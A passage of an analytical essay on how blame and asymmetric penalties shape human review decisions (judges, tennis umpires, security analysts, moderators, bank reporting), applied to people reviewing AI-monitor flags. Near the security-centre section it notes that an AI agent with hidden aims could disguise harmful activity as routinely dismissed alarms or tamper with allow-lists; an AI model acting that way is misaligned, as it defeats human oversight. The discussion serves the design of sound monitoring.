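The Kentucky recommendation made the risky choice safer for the judge, but a monitor's flag makes it more dangerous for the reviewer to take the risky choice of dismissing the flag. An AI company could borrow the Kentucky approach by writing down when reviewers may dismiss a flag, for example when the agent sent the data to a contractor on an approved list. If such a dismissal later proved wrong, much of the blame would fall on the people who wrote the rule. Reviewers might then dismiss more of the flags they already believed to be false,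 even if the monitor stayed the same.

### Judges before an election

Studying the same kind of decision as pressure rises and falls helps distinguish fear of blame from obedience. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

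If judges followed the algorithm out of a sense of duty, their compliance should not peak just before an election. This study is also closer to AI monitoring than the one in Kentucky, because the algorithm was recommending the cautious choice and electoral pressure made judges more willing to accept it. However, some judges may have become tougher on high-risk defendants to please voters, whatever the algorithm recommended. They would still be responding to blame, but not specifically to blame for overriding the algorithm.

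The extra caution seems to have achieved little, since pretrial misconduct barely changed. This is somewhat surprising. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so following it more often should have helped. The additional detentions may have been too few to affect the overall rate, or judges may have given up some of their better overrides along with the bad ones.

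### Umpires whom a machine could overrule

Blame can also distort decisions when people don't see the machine's opinion first. From 2006, players at many professional tennis tournaments could challenge an official's call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 589 men's matches played under this system with 109 from before it. Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at the earlier matches, so the researchers could count officials' mistakes in both periods.

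A wrong "out" call causes officials more trouble than a wrong "in" call. If a ball called in was really out, the correction normally settles the point. If a ball called out was really in, the call has already stopped play, and the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which the players may dispute. Officials began to make fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

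Officials shifted towards calling balls "in", even though challenges corrected wrong "in" calls more often than wrong "out" calls (34% versus 22% among balls within 100 mm of the line). If they had simply wanted to avoid public corrections, they would have shifted towards "out" instead. They apparently cared more about how unpleasant a correction would be than about how likely it was.

Tennis umpires also adjusted within a match. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, they shifted their close calls away from the type of mistake it had exposed, and shifted them further when the mistake was a wrong "out" call. The shift was smaller when a challenge failed, so being challenged does not fully explain the response to reversals.

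Learning could explain part of the pattern. Before the change, officials called "in" on 42.8% of balls landing within 20 mm of the line, and afterwards on 49.0%. If about half of such balls land in, officials had been calling too many out, and public corrections may have taught them to stop. The tournaments in the two periods also differed. When Almog and colleagues compared only events held in both periods, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. A leading official from the time told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

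There was no sign that officials became careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their errors. Accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not decline overall, although it got worse for serves landing within 20 mm. But the mix of mistakes can matter more than the total. Almog and colleagues calculate that if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, anyone who ignores the officials' reaction will overestimate the value of the review system. Whether an AI company that fears a leak 19 times as much as a wasted investigation would also overestimate the value of review if it ignored its reviewers' reaction depends on which mistake they had learned to avoid.

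### How exposed are reviewers at AI companies?

Judges, doctors and umpires make decisions that outsiders can trace to them. A judge can lose an election, a patient can sue a doctor, and a stadium crowd can watch a replay of an umpire's mistake. Someone who reviews AI flags works inside a company, and the public is unlikely to learn who dismissed a particular flag. This reviewer therefore probably expects less blame and is less influenced by it when making decisions.

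But reviewers may have less protection than judges or doctors. An employer can usually dismiss an employee more easily than voters can remove a judge, and doctors have malpractice insurance. After a serious incident, the company's own records would show exactly who closed the flag and when. An unnecessary detention never shows up as a mistake in a bail hearing, but at an AI company, the incident team finds out when a reviewer has upheld a false alarm. A wrongly dismissed flag may stay unnoticed unless the harm surfaces. Reviewers might then fear frequent small complaints about wasted investigations more than one unlikely disaster. The evidence from judges is a good reason to expect that blame affects reviewers' decisions at AI companies, but it does not establish in which direction.

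### Answering for the way a decision was made

Pressure does not always make people defensive. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that people in an experiment used AI advice more appropriately when the stakes were high, and rejected wrong advice more often. Judges before an election, by contrast, became more likely to follow advice, with no clear gain. One plausible reason is that judges mainly have to fear one kind of mistake, releasing someone who goes on to offend, while participants in an experiment usually have reason to avoid both kinds.

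In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Mark Burdick, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that a sense of accountability reduced automation bias in a test with two groups of participants. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

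Those participants could not protect themselves just by agreeing with the machine, because agreeing when it was wrong also counted against them. The results are encouraging for organisations that can hold reviewers responsible for wrongly upholding flags as well as wrongly dismissing them, but the tasks were simulated, with no real victims and no risk to participants' careers.

Organisations also have to choose whether to judge people by how their decisions turned out (outcome accountability) or by how they reached them (process accountability). One question Sluga sets out to answer in *Hour of Judgment* is whether scrutiny of the process produces more accurate judgment. One argument for process accountability is that reviewers of rare events will dismiss a few real flags even at the right threshold, and outcome accountability punishes them for those dismissals even though each was correct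 on the evidence.

Under process accountability, a supervisor would ask whether the reviewer had looked up who owned the storage address and sensibly estimated the chance of harm. The supervisor can ask this the next day, without waiting for a leak that may never be discovered. A penalty for deciding without looking applies equally to upholding and dismissing, so it gives reviewers a reason to read the case but doesn't shift their threshold. The penalty would not cancel the effect of a long dismissal form.

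The second *Nature Health* scenario is a small example of people giving credit for a good process even after a terrible outcome. More than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice, so a good process only partly protects a reviewer from blame by people who know the outcome. Supervisors could reduce the effect of this knowledge by assessing the reviewer's work before they learn what happened.

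Reviewers could also pass a process check without doing the work it is meant to verify. They could open the ownership record without reading it, much as clinicians rushed through the compulsory pain assessments. Checking only some decisions creates another problem. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that under the challenge system Major League Baseball adopted in 2026, umpires judge every pitch but receive explicit correction only on the calls that players contest. If a company checked only dismissed flags, its reviewers would likewise receive correction on only some of their decisions, and they could avoid scrutiny altogether by upholding every flag.

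## Which is dearer in a security operations centre, closing an alarm or escalating it?

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, often around the clock. Its analysts are more like reviewers of AI flags than doctors or judges are, because they read logs of activity that somebody else started and usually gain nothing if that activity goes ahead. Closing an alarm or alert means dismissing it, and escalating it means passing it to someone more senior.

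Software does most of the sorting before an analyst sees anything. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Mulligan (2014), finance chief of the retailer Target, said the company logged more than a billion activities on an average day. Its tools narrowed these to a few hundred events for the security operations centre, where staff opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment.

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual division of labour. Junior (tier 1) analysts make the first check and escalate whatever exceeds their remit or skill. Tier 2 analysts read the junior's report, work out which systems an attack has reached, and can block the activity or deactivate an account. Large organisations may have specialists above tier 2, and some centres have no tiers.

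### Correct alarms about harmless activity

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviews with 21 at seven centres, five of them run by outside contractors. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. Two survey respondents gave figures for their own work. One said that only one in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, and the other found 50 in every 200 to be legitimate.

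Most of the alarms behind the 99% were what one interviewee called benign triggers. The tool had correctly detected activity it was set to flag, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. One contractor's customer sold a product whose name included "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database, and the contractor could not switch the rule off.

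The flag on the customer records would also be a benign trigger if the storage address belonged to an authorised contractor. Better detection would not help unless the monitor also had information about the contract.

To close such an alarm, an analyst needs to know about the business as well as the technology. Analysts at one centre investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Another team investigated many unusual network messages that came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the network staff who sat next to them knew nothing about the messages.

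Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said that false alarms were not a major problem. Thirteen of the 18 worked in-house, where staff may find it easier to learn what is normal. They also adjusted their tools continually to stop harmless activity from raising alarms. This dismisses a whole class of alarms at once, much as Claude Code users can allow a whole class of commands. One manager said he could eliminate every false alarm this way, but would then miss some real attacks.

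### Minutes, tickets and targets

None of these studies timed closing and escalating separately. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) estimated with senior staff that assessing one alert takes about ten minutes, whichever way the analyst decides. Closing the alert then requires enough evidence that the activity is harmless, while an analyst can escalate it on suspicion but has to write it up.

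Writing the case for an escalation can be demanding. Kersten and colleagues explain that a junior analyst needs evidence that persuades a senior analyst, and that someone may then have to persuade the affected organisation to interrupt its business. Centres differ in what they expect a ticket to contain. Analysts may also document the alarms they close, but escalation seems to require more writing, unlike at the invented company, where dismissal requires a 12-minute form.

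Speed targets put pressure on analysts but don't necessarily favour closing or escalating. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that his team had 30 minutes to deal with the most urgent attacks and 48 hours for the least urgent, and met the target 87% of the time. Managers also tracked tickets per analyst and the average time to close an incident. According to earlier fieldwork that Alahmadi and colleagues cite, some centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close. A busy junior can improve the figures by passing on doubtful cases if an escalated ticket counts as finished, but closing the alarm is better for the figures if an escalated ticket stays open under the junior's name.

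Half of the analysts who discussed these measures with Kokulu and colleagues called them inefficient, compared with 10% of the managers. One analyst complained that managers counted events without allowing for false alarms, which made a centre appear to be improving. Both groups were small, so the gap is only suggestive, but a manager who thinks the targets are harmless may not know what behaviour they reward.

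There is little evidence about how senior staff regard a junior who escalates too often. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 analysts what they did when unsure. Of these, 92% said they consulted colleagues, and 33% said they would open a ticket and pass the case on. This may be because formal escalation takes more writing or poses a greater risk to an analyst's reputation, or simply because asking a colleague is quicker.

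### Contractors and in-house teams

Contractors probably risk more by closing an alarm than by escalating it. An engineer at one contractor told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts were "afraid not to raise them to the customer" and raised a lot of alarms to be on the safe side. The researchers attribute this to fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. The evidence is better for the fear of looking incompetent, because the interviewee they quote about fines was talking about systems going down, not missed attacks.

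The division of work also makes escalation easy for a contractor. At one firm, analysts notified the customer but had no authority to shut anything down, so the customer had to decide what to do about the alarm. Contractors also see only the data that customers agree to share, which makes it harder to establish that something is harmless. Customers do push back, and staff at one contractor reviewed past tickets with them to find alarms the customers did not really want to hear about.

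An in-house analyst can easily get a second opinion. The head of security at one in-house centre described an analyst turning round to ask a manager who sat three feet away. The analyst then doesn't have to decide alone to close a doubtful alarm, and the manager shares the blame if closing it was a mistake. Escalating gives colleagues more work and may interrupt the employer's business. Closing may therefore be the easier choice for in-house analysts, but Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed people at only two in-house centres.

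An industry survey also supports this. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than a third of respondents ignored alerts when the queue was full, and that in-house teams did so more than contractors. The market researcher IDC ran the survey with FireEye, which sold security tools, and the answers are self-reported.

### A procedure that applies to both answers

Kersten and colleagues tested whether junior analysts would make better decisions with a checklist. They recruited ten students who had just started as junior analysts at a commercial centre in the Netherlands. Each analyst judged whether 80 alerts were worth escalating. Five of them followed a new four-stage procedure: they checked whether the alert was relevant, looked for related alerts, examined the affected computer, and looked for evidence that an attack had succeeded.

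A senior analyst had independently judged 50 of the 200 alerts in the experiment, including all 22 from simulated attacks, so the researchers could grade 100 decisions in each group.

| | With procedure | Without procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Alerts worth escalating, but closed | 5 of 44 | 15 of 44 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 3 of 56 | 3 of 56 |
| All escalations, marked or not | 67 of 400 | 47 of 400 |

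The procedure reduced misses by two-thirds without increasing false escalations among the marked alerts. Ten of the 20 extra escalations were correct and came from the marked set. The other ten were alerts from ordinary traffic that the senior analyst had not judged, so many were probably false alarms.

Analysts without the procedure often closed an alert after checking one thing. One dismissed possible contact with an attacker's server because the exchange contained fewer than 50 data packets, a cut-off relevant to a different kind of attack, repeated password guessing. An analyst with the procedure said alerts of a certain type were "never interesting for us", but escalated one after finding related evidence.

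Both groups had to explain each decision in plain English, so requiring reasons was not enough to prevent the 15 misses. The improvement came with instructions on what to look at. The procedure group also had to record what they found at every step, whether they closed the alert or escalated it. Work that is the same for both choices cancels out in the threshold formula, so this paperwork gave analysts no reason to prefer either one.

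The comparison has weaknesses. Recruits were not randomly assigned (the first five got the procedure and the next five did not), and the first five also received extra training. Kersten and colleagues did not measure how much time the procedure added, which a centre with hundreds of alarms a day would need to know before adopting it.

### Right verdicts with poor reasons

Moosmann and colleagues studied the reasons analysts give for their decisions. In April 2025 they gave 12 full-time analysts at one centre in the German-speaking region six real cases, each a few weeks old, from the centre's records. The analysts had their usual tools but could not consult colleagues or use AI. They had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat and explain why in their own words.

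Of 72 verdicts, 60 (83%) were correct and 12 were wrong or missing. Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a valid explanation, while 35 had a wrong or vague one and three had none. Three researchers judged the explanations and accepted those that showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst.

| What set off the alarm | Real threat? | Correct verdicts, of 12 | Valid explanations |
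|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan | No | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted developer traffic | No | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection checks | Unclear | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated WiFi transmissions | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | Yes | 10 | 4 |

Moosmann and colleagues count the Windows case as harmless in their results but call it a true alarm in a footnote. The explanations they list by case also add up to 23, one more than the total they report. Neither discrepancy changes the overall conclusion.

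The problem is clearest in the developer traffic. Eleven analysts knew the alarm was false, but only one identified the rule that permitted the traffic, and one of the three researchers thought even that answer was too vague. Some analysts said they had relied on a sense that the activity looked normal. Confidence and years of experience did not reliably predict good explanations. The best performers compared several parts of the log and checked the centre's asset database for the computers involved.

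Analysts often complained of missing information. Nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the database, but it was hard to find under time pressure. Some may also have understood a case but explained it badly, because they had only about five minutes for each and were not used to writing such answers, so the study probably understates what they knew.

In the three clearly harmless cases, analysts correctly dismissed 32 alarms but gave a valid explanation for only 12. If the centre had refused to close any alarm without a valid explanation, it would have sent back the other 20 correct decisions, but it would also have caught all four wrong dismissals of real threats. Five unnecessary reviews for each missed threat caught might be worthwhile.

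But a third or more of the cases in this exercise were real threats. The rule would send back roughly 160 correct dismissals for every miss it caught if the error rates stayed the same and the base rate were the invented company's 2%. If a miss is as bad as 19 wasted two-hour investigations, each second look would then have to take less than about 14 minutes to be worthwhile. This is a rough figure from a very small sample, and it assumes that a supervisor can recognise a valid explanation without knowing the answer, which the researchers knew.

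A less strict rule would accept any text, and analysts would soon learn what was enough. For the contact with an attacker's server, some wrote only "Suspected Botnet", the name of the alarm. Hospital doctors wrote even less on their override forms. The alarm's name is also easier to pass off as a reason for escalating than for closing, because a reason for closing has to come from something other than the alarm. A rule that demands a reason for both decisions may therefore still make closing more work.

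### Warnings that reached Target's security staff

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of some 40 million payment cards from Target. According to the Senate Commerce Committee majority staff's report, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), FireEye's detection software raised urgent alerts on 30 November and again around 2 December, when the thieves installed and updated the program that would send the data out. They began sending out the stolen data on 2 December. Target removed most of the malicious software on 15 December, three days after the Justice Department contacted the company.

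Target's security team in Bangalore noticed an alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, as Alahmadi and colleagues recount, so a junior analyst's mistake does not explain the failure. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), relaying a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that the Minneapolis team did not react. Mulligan's account differs slightly. He told the Senate that security staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and that Target was now questioning their judgments.

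Escalation therefore only moves the decision to someone else, who faces consequences of their own. Acting on the alarm might have meant disconnecting servers in the busiest shopping weeks of the year, and the team would have got no credit for doing that over a false alarm. This is a guess, however, because none of these accounts establishes what the staff in Minneapolis thought or what they stood to lose. The Senate staff, who relied on press reports and outside analyses, suggest only that the alert, generically named "malware.binary", could have looked like a false positive if the system raised alarms often.

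Hindsight also makes the alert look more conspicuous than it was. At a few hundred events a day, Target's staff would have received several thousand between the first FireEye alert and the call from the Justice Department. The case shows that a correct alarm can fail after somebody has escalated it, but not how often that happens or whether a cost asymmetry was to blame.

### From network alarms to AI agents

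Many flags on AI agents are likely to be benign triggers. An agent may delete a database because its owner asked it to, or try to get around a safeguard as part of a colleague's test. Such tests resemble the scheduled scan in Moosmann and colleagues' experiment. All 12 analysts recognised that scan and most could explain it, because the asset database identified the scanner. A searchable list of planned tests and permitted destinations might help people who review AI flags in the same way.

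AI companies that review their own agents resemble in-house centres more than contractors. Their reviewers can usually ask an agent's owner what it was supposed to do, and any escalation adds work for their own colleagues on the incident team. A company that pays an outside firm to review its flags should expect more escalations, particularly if it complains about misses but never about false alarms.

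Unlike doctors answering drug alerts, security analysts also face opponents. Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen (2025), in *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness*, interviewed 12 analysts at five centres and found that they coped with their workload by switching between careful and automatic handling. An attacker who knows which alarms analysts close automatically has a reason to make harmful activity look like those alarms. A capable AI agent with hidden aims might do the same.

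A long record of false alarms of one kind is weaker evidence that the next one is false in a security operations centre than in a hospital, because an adversary may deliberately choose activity that raises the same kind of alarm. Reviewers can still close familiar flags quickly, but they should confirm the fact that makes the activity harmless, not just that it resembles earlier cases. The agent must not be able to edit the list of planned tests or permitted destinations, because reviewers rely on those records for this check.

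## What do content moderation and bank monitoring show about one-sided penalties?

In 2017 Germany threatened social media companies with heavy fines for leaving illegal posts online, and American authorities have long fined banks for failing to report suspicious customers. These fines did not apply to removing legal posts or reporting innocent customers. They fall on the company, not on the employee who reviews a flag, so their effect on reviewers depends on how the company responds.

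### How companies score their moderators

A Facebook post goes to a human moderator when software detects a possible violation or a user reports one, according to a VICE magazine article from when the company had about 7,500 moderators. The software was very good at finding pornography and spam but worse at finding hate speech. Moderators uphold a flag by removing the post and dismiss it by leaving the post up.

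Auditors then check some of these decisions. According to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), the company audited a sample every week and also audited the auditors. In theory, any two moderators would make the same decision about the same post. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association, distinguishes wrong removals, wrong decisions to leave a post up, and cases where the moderator was right to act but took the wrong action.

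Some moderators at Cognizant, a Facebook contractor, said they could lose their jobs if their accuracy score was too low, VICE reports. Facebook denied setting quotas, but moderators quoted in HeraldNet's *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* said constant measurement of their accuracy put them under just as much pressure. Moderators could dispute a score, but a 2020 report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that disputes took time and attention and soured the atmosphere. These accounts are several years old, though The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) still describes low pay and gruelling targets.

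None of these accounts mentions a heavier personal penalty for one kind of mistake than for the other. But even equal penalties can distort decisions when the mistakes do unequal harm. In the earlier example, where a miss does 19 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, adding a personal penalty of 20 for either mistake raises the decision threshold from 5% to 35%. As the penalty grows, the threshold approaches 50%, and moderators give whichever answer the auditor is more likely to give. A simple accuracy score therefore makes moderators too reluctant to remove posts that would do grave harm if left up. A company could correct this by deducting more for the worse mistake.

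Moderators have less to fear from users. Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, interviewed a dozen current and former Cognizant employees, all of whom had signed non-disclosure agreements. The secrecy was meant partly to protect them from people angry about a decision.

### Germany's fines for leaving posts up

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required platforms to delete "obviously unlawful content" within 24 hours. Platforms that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish reports twice a year (Heldt 2019, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*). Fines could reach €50 million. Leuzinger argues that platforms would rather delete a little too much than risk such a fine. The threshold formula supports this argument, because the law raised the cost of leaving up an illegal post but not the cost of removing a lawful one. The deadline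 also left little time to investigate doubtful cases.

*Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (The Future of Free Speech, 2024) provides evidence of over-removal. Legal experts examined comments deleted from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. In the two German samples, 99.7% and 98.9% of the deleted comments were legal. Tech Policy Press' article on the study, *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*, links the German result to the NetzDG law.

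But at least 87.5% of deleted comments were legal in every sample, including those from France and Sweden, so NetzDG can't be the main reason platforms delete lawful comments. A legal comment may still break a platform's rules, and a page's owner may have deleted it under the page's own rules. The study also has no comparison with deletions before the law.

The platforms' first reports under NetzDG seemed to show under-blocking rather than over-blocking. The platforms rejected most complaints, and Twitter acted on only about 11%, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. Members of Germany's governing CDU/CSU group saw no evidence of over-blocking yet. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* concludes that the law did not significantly change the behaviour of Google and Twitter, which rejected almost four-fifths of complaints.

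These rejection rates don't show whether platforms removed too much either. Twitter acted on 11% of complaints, which would have been too many if only 5% were justified and too few if 30% were. The Counter Extremism Project also points out that companies could avoid the risk of severe liability by removing posts under their own standards instead of under NetzDG. Counts of NetzDG complaints may therefore miss some of the removals the law encouraged.

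In a 2020 test, the Counter Extremism Project reported videos that it considered illegal, and YouTube removed only 35% of them. YouTube sometimes blocked one video but left another with identical content online. The group wants platforms to remove more, and it chose the videos, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, treating identical videos differently is inconsistent, and YouTube's decisions may also have been biased in one direction. A platform this inconsistent could delete many lawful comments and still leave most illegal videos up. NetzDG clearly gave companies a reason to remove too much, but the evidence does not establish how much they responded to it.

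### Paperwork for removing a post

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, also requires platforms to deal with illegal content, but it creates work for a platform that upholds a flag and removes a post. Article 17 requires the platform to give the person who posted it a specific reason. Article 20 requires larger platforms to let that person complain free of charge for at least six months. A complaint means a second review, which cannot be left to software alone.

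Leaving a post up can also create work for the platform, because a user who reported it can complain. But when software flagged the post and no user reported it, only removal creates this work.

The duty's effect on a moderator depends on how the platform fulfils it. If the moderator picks a rule from a menu and software writes the explanation, the duty adds a few seconds of work. The hospital evidence suggests that this would change few decisions. An appeal is more of a deterrent, since it takes up a colleague's time and may expose a mistake. The Act also allows heavy fines for platforms that neglect their duties on illegal content, so overall it could increase or reduce removals.

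### Meta's higher bar for removal

In December 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. The following month it announced changes to reduce these mistakes. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta began requiring its automated systems to be more confident before removing a post, and in some cases required several layers of review.

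Requiring two reviewers to agree before removing a post reduces wrong removals but leaves more harmful posts up. Suppose each reviewer alone would remove 90% of harmful flagged posts and 10% of harmless ones. If they judge independently, together they remove 1% of the harmless posts but only 81% of the harmful ones, so the share of harmful flagged posts left up rises from 10% to 19%.

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the second quarter, it had cut them by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meanwhile, violent and graphic content made up a growing share of what people viewed on Facebook.

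| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely changes to reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

Meta gave no figure for the second quarter of 2025 but acknowledged that its changes to reduce mistakes had raised the share of harmful content. The later increase is harder to interpret because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes it mainly to new training and workflows that affected how reviewers labelled the samples used for measurement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that AI would help measure harmful content in subsequent reports, which makes the latest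 figures less comparable with the first.

Wrong removals are also hard to compare over time. Meta measures precision, the share of its removals that were correct, by having staff relabel a sample. Its first global figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The December 2024 estimate implied that 80% to 90% of removals were correct, so precision seems to have improved much less than one might expect from the 75% drop in mistakes in the United States.

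A likely reason is that Meta removed far less. It took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If a company halves its removals and the same share of them is wrong, it also halves its mistakes. The figures for mistakes cover the United States and the precision figures cover the world, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

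Meta did more than raise thresholds and add extra review. It switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, and for less serious violations it relied more on user reports instead of searching for them itself. The digital rights group SMEX notes that the January changes also affected how Meta assessed violations such as hate speech, so some posts that used to count as violations may no longer have counted. During the same period, Meta began testing notes written by users and let language models remove posts from review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts were harmless. There was no comparison group, so the figures can't be used to determine how much any one change contributed.

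### Why heavy fines can make reports useless

Banks use software to flag unusual transactions. Staff clear the alert or pass it on, and the bank may then file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) cites a FinCEN estimate that filing takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. That time should discourage needless reports, but banks have paid fines of $24 million to $50 million for failing to report and nothing for reporting too much.

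Takáts models a bank that handles a transaction that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to check the transaction, which gives it imperfect information, and then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how strongly the bank suspected laundering, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

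Suppose that 2% of transactions are laundering and that the bank's check is right nine times in ten. A reassuring check leaves a 0.23% chance of laundering, while a worrying one raises the chance to 15.5%. Suppose also that a check costs $10 and a report $200, and that the government discovers the truth about 1% of unreported transactions. In the model, the government would then find it worthwhile to uncover the truth about 69% of reported transactions.

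If the fine is below about $184,000, the bank saves money by not checking. Between about $184,000 and $8.8 million, it checks every transaction and reports only the worrying ones, as the government wants. Above $8.8 million, even a reassuring check leaves an expected fine of more than $200, so the bank reports everything.

Once the bank reports everything, its reports no longer show which transactions are suspicious, so the government has to spread its effort evenly. The share of laundering it catches falls from 62% to 9%, the same as if the bank had never checked anything. More reports have made the system worse, which is what Takáts means by "crying wolf".

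In Takáts's model, any transaction could turn out to be laundering, so the bank always has some doubt, unlike a reviewer who can become certain that a flag is false. If the fine is large enough, the bank's doubt justifies a report.

Takáts suggests lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, or a fee that banks pay for each report. In the example, a $200 fee would double the upper limit on useful fines to about $17.7 million. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so banks would still have a reason to report selectively but wouldn't pay more on average. The model also implies that fines should be lower when laundering is more harmful, because the government then investigates more and banks are more likely to be fined.

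Cheaper reporting can have the opposite effect to a fee. If software cut the cost of a report from $200 to $20, the upper limit on the fine would fall to $884,000. A $5 million fine that had encouraged careful reporting would now make the bank report everything.

### Did banks cry wolf?

Takáts finds a pattern in American data that fits the model. Fines and restitution payments rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered remained stable. FinCEN worried in 2005 that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the activity was suspicious. However, prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and there was no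 comparison group of banks facing lighter fines.

A study with a comparison group found better results from enforcement. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly when the authorities followed up with action such as a reprimand or a fine. Both high-quality and low-quality reports increased. The researchers worked for the authorities that carry out the inspections, but their method is stronger than a comparison of national trends.

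dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, are less optimistic about Italy. They studied 2009 to 2012, just after the country began to rely more on bankers' own judgment of risk and less on standard criteria. They conclude that needless reports probably increased and, using their model, infer that missed laundering decreased.

The two Italian studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because a bank that lowers its threshold will report both more real laundering and more harmless transactions. Takáts's model also predicts that pressure helps at first and does damage only when it becomes excessive, and Italian banks may have been below that point. Research that Gara and colleagues cite found that reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks, but only more numerous in the United States,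 where supervisors relied on harsh sanctions. Two countries are too few to establish that the sanctions caused the difference.

Suspicious activity reports seem to be of some use to American investigators. In nearly 80% of the US tax authority's criminal investigations, the main subject was linked to such a report, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). But this does not rule out banks filing too many reports, because the figure would be 100% if they reported every customer. A better test would be the share of reports that helped an investigation.

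### A record that nobody requires

Banks also document decisions not to report suspicious activity. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other regulators said that banks have no duty to do so. FinCEN had encouraged the practice since 2006 but never required it. If a bank still wants a record, a short statement is usually enough. A Treasury official had earlier acknowledged complaints that the documentation was becoming burdensome, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

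The guidance should make it easier to dismiss an alert, but it does not change any existing rule or reduce the fines for missing a crime. *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, still calls it prudent to document decisions not to report. A written reason may protect a bank if an examiner later questions the decision. If an organisation abolishes a form, its staff may therefore keep writing the same explanation to protect themselves.

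There is little evidence so far of any effect on reporting. American institutions filed a record 4.1 million reports in 2025, 8% more than in 2024, but the guidance applied for less than three months of that year. Published totals also leave out follow-up reports on continuing activity, which make up about 15% of filings, according to *More SARs, not better ones* (Butler, 2026). Under the same guidance, banks need not conduct a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued. If they file fewer follow-up reports as a result, the published totals will not show the drop.

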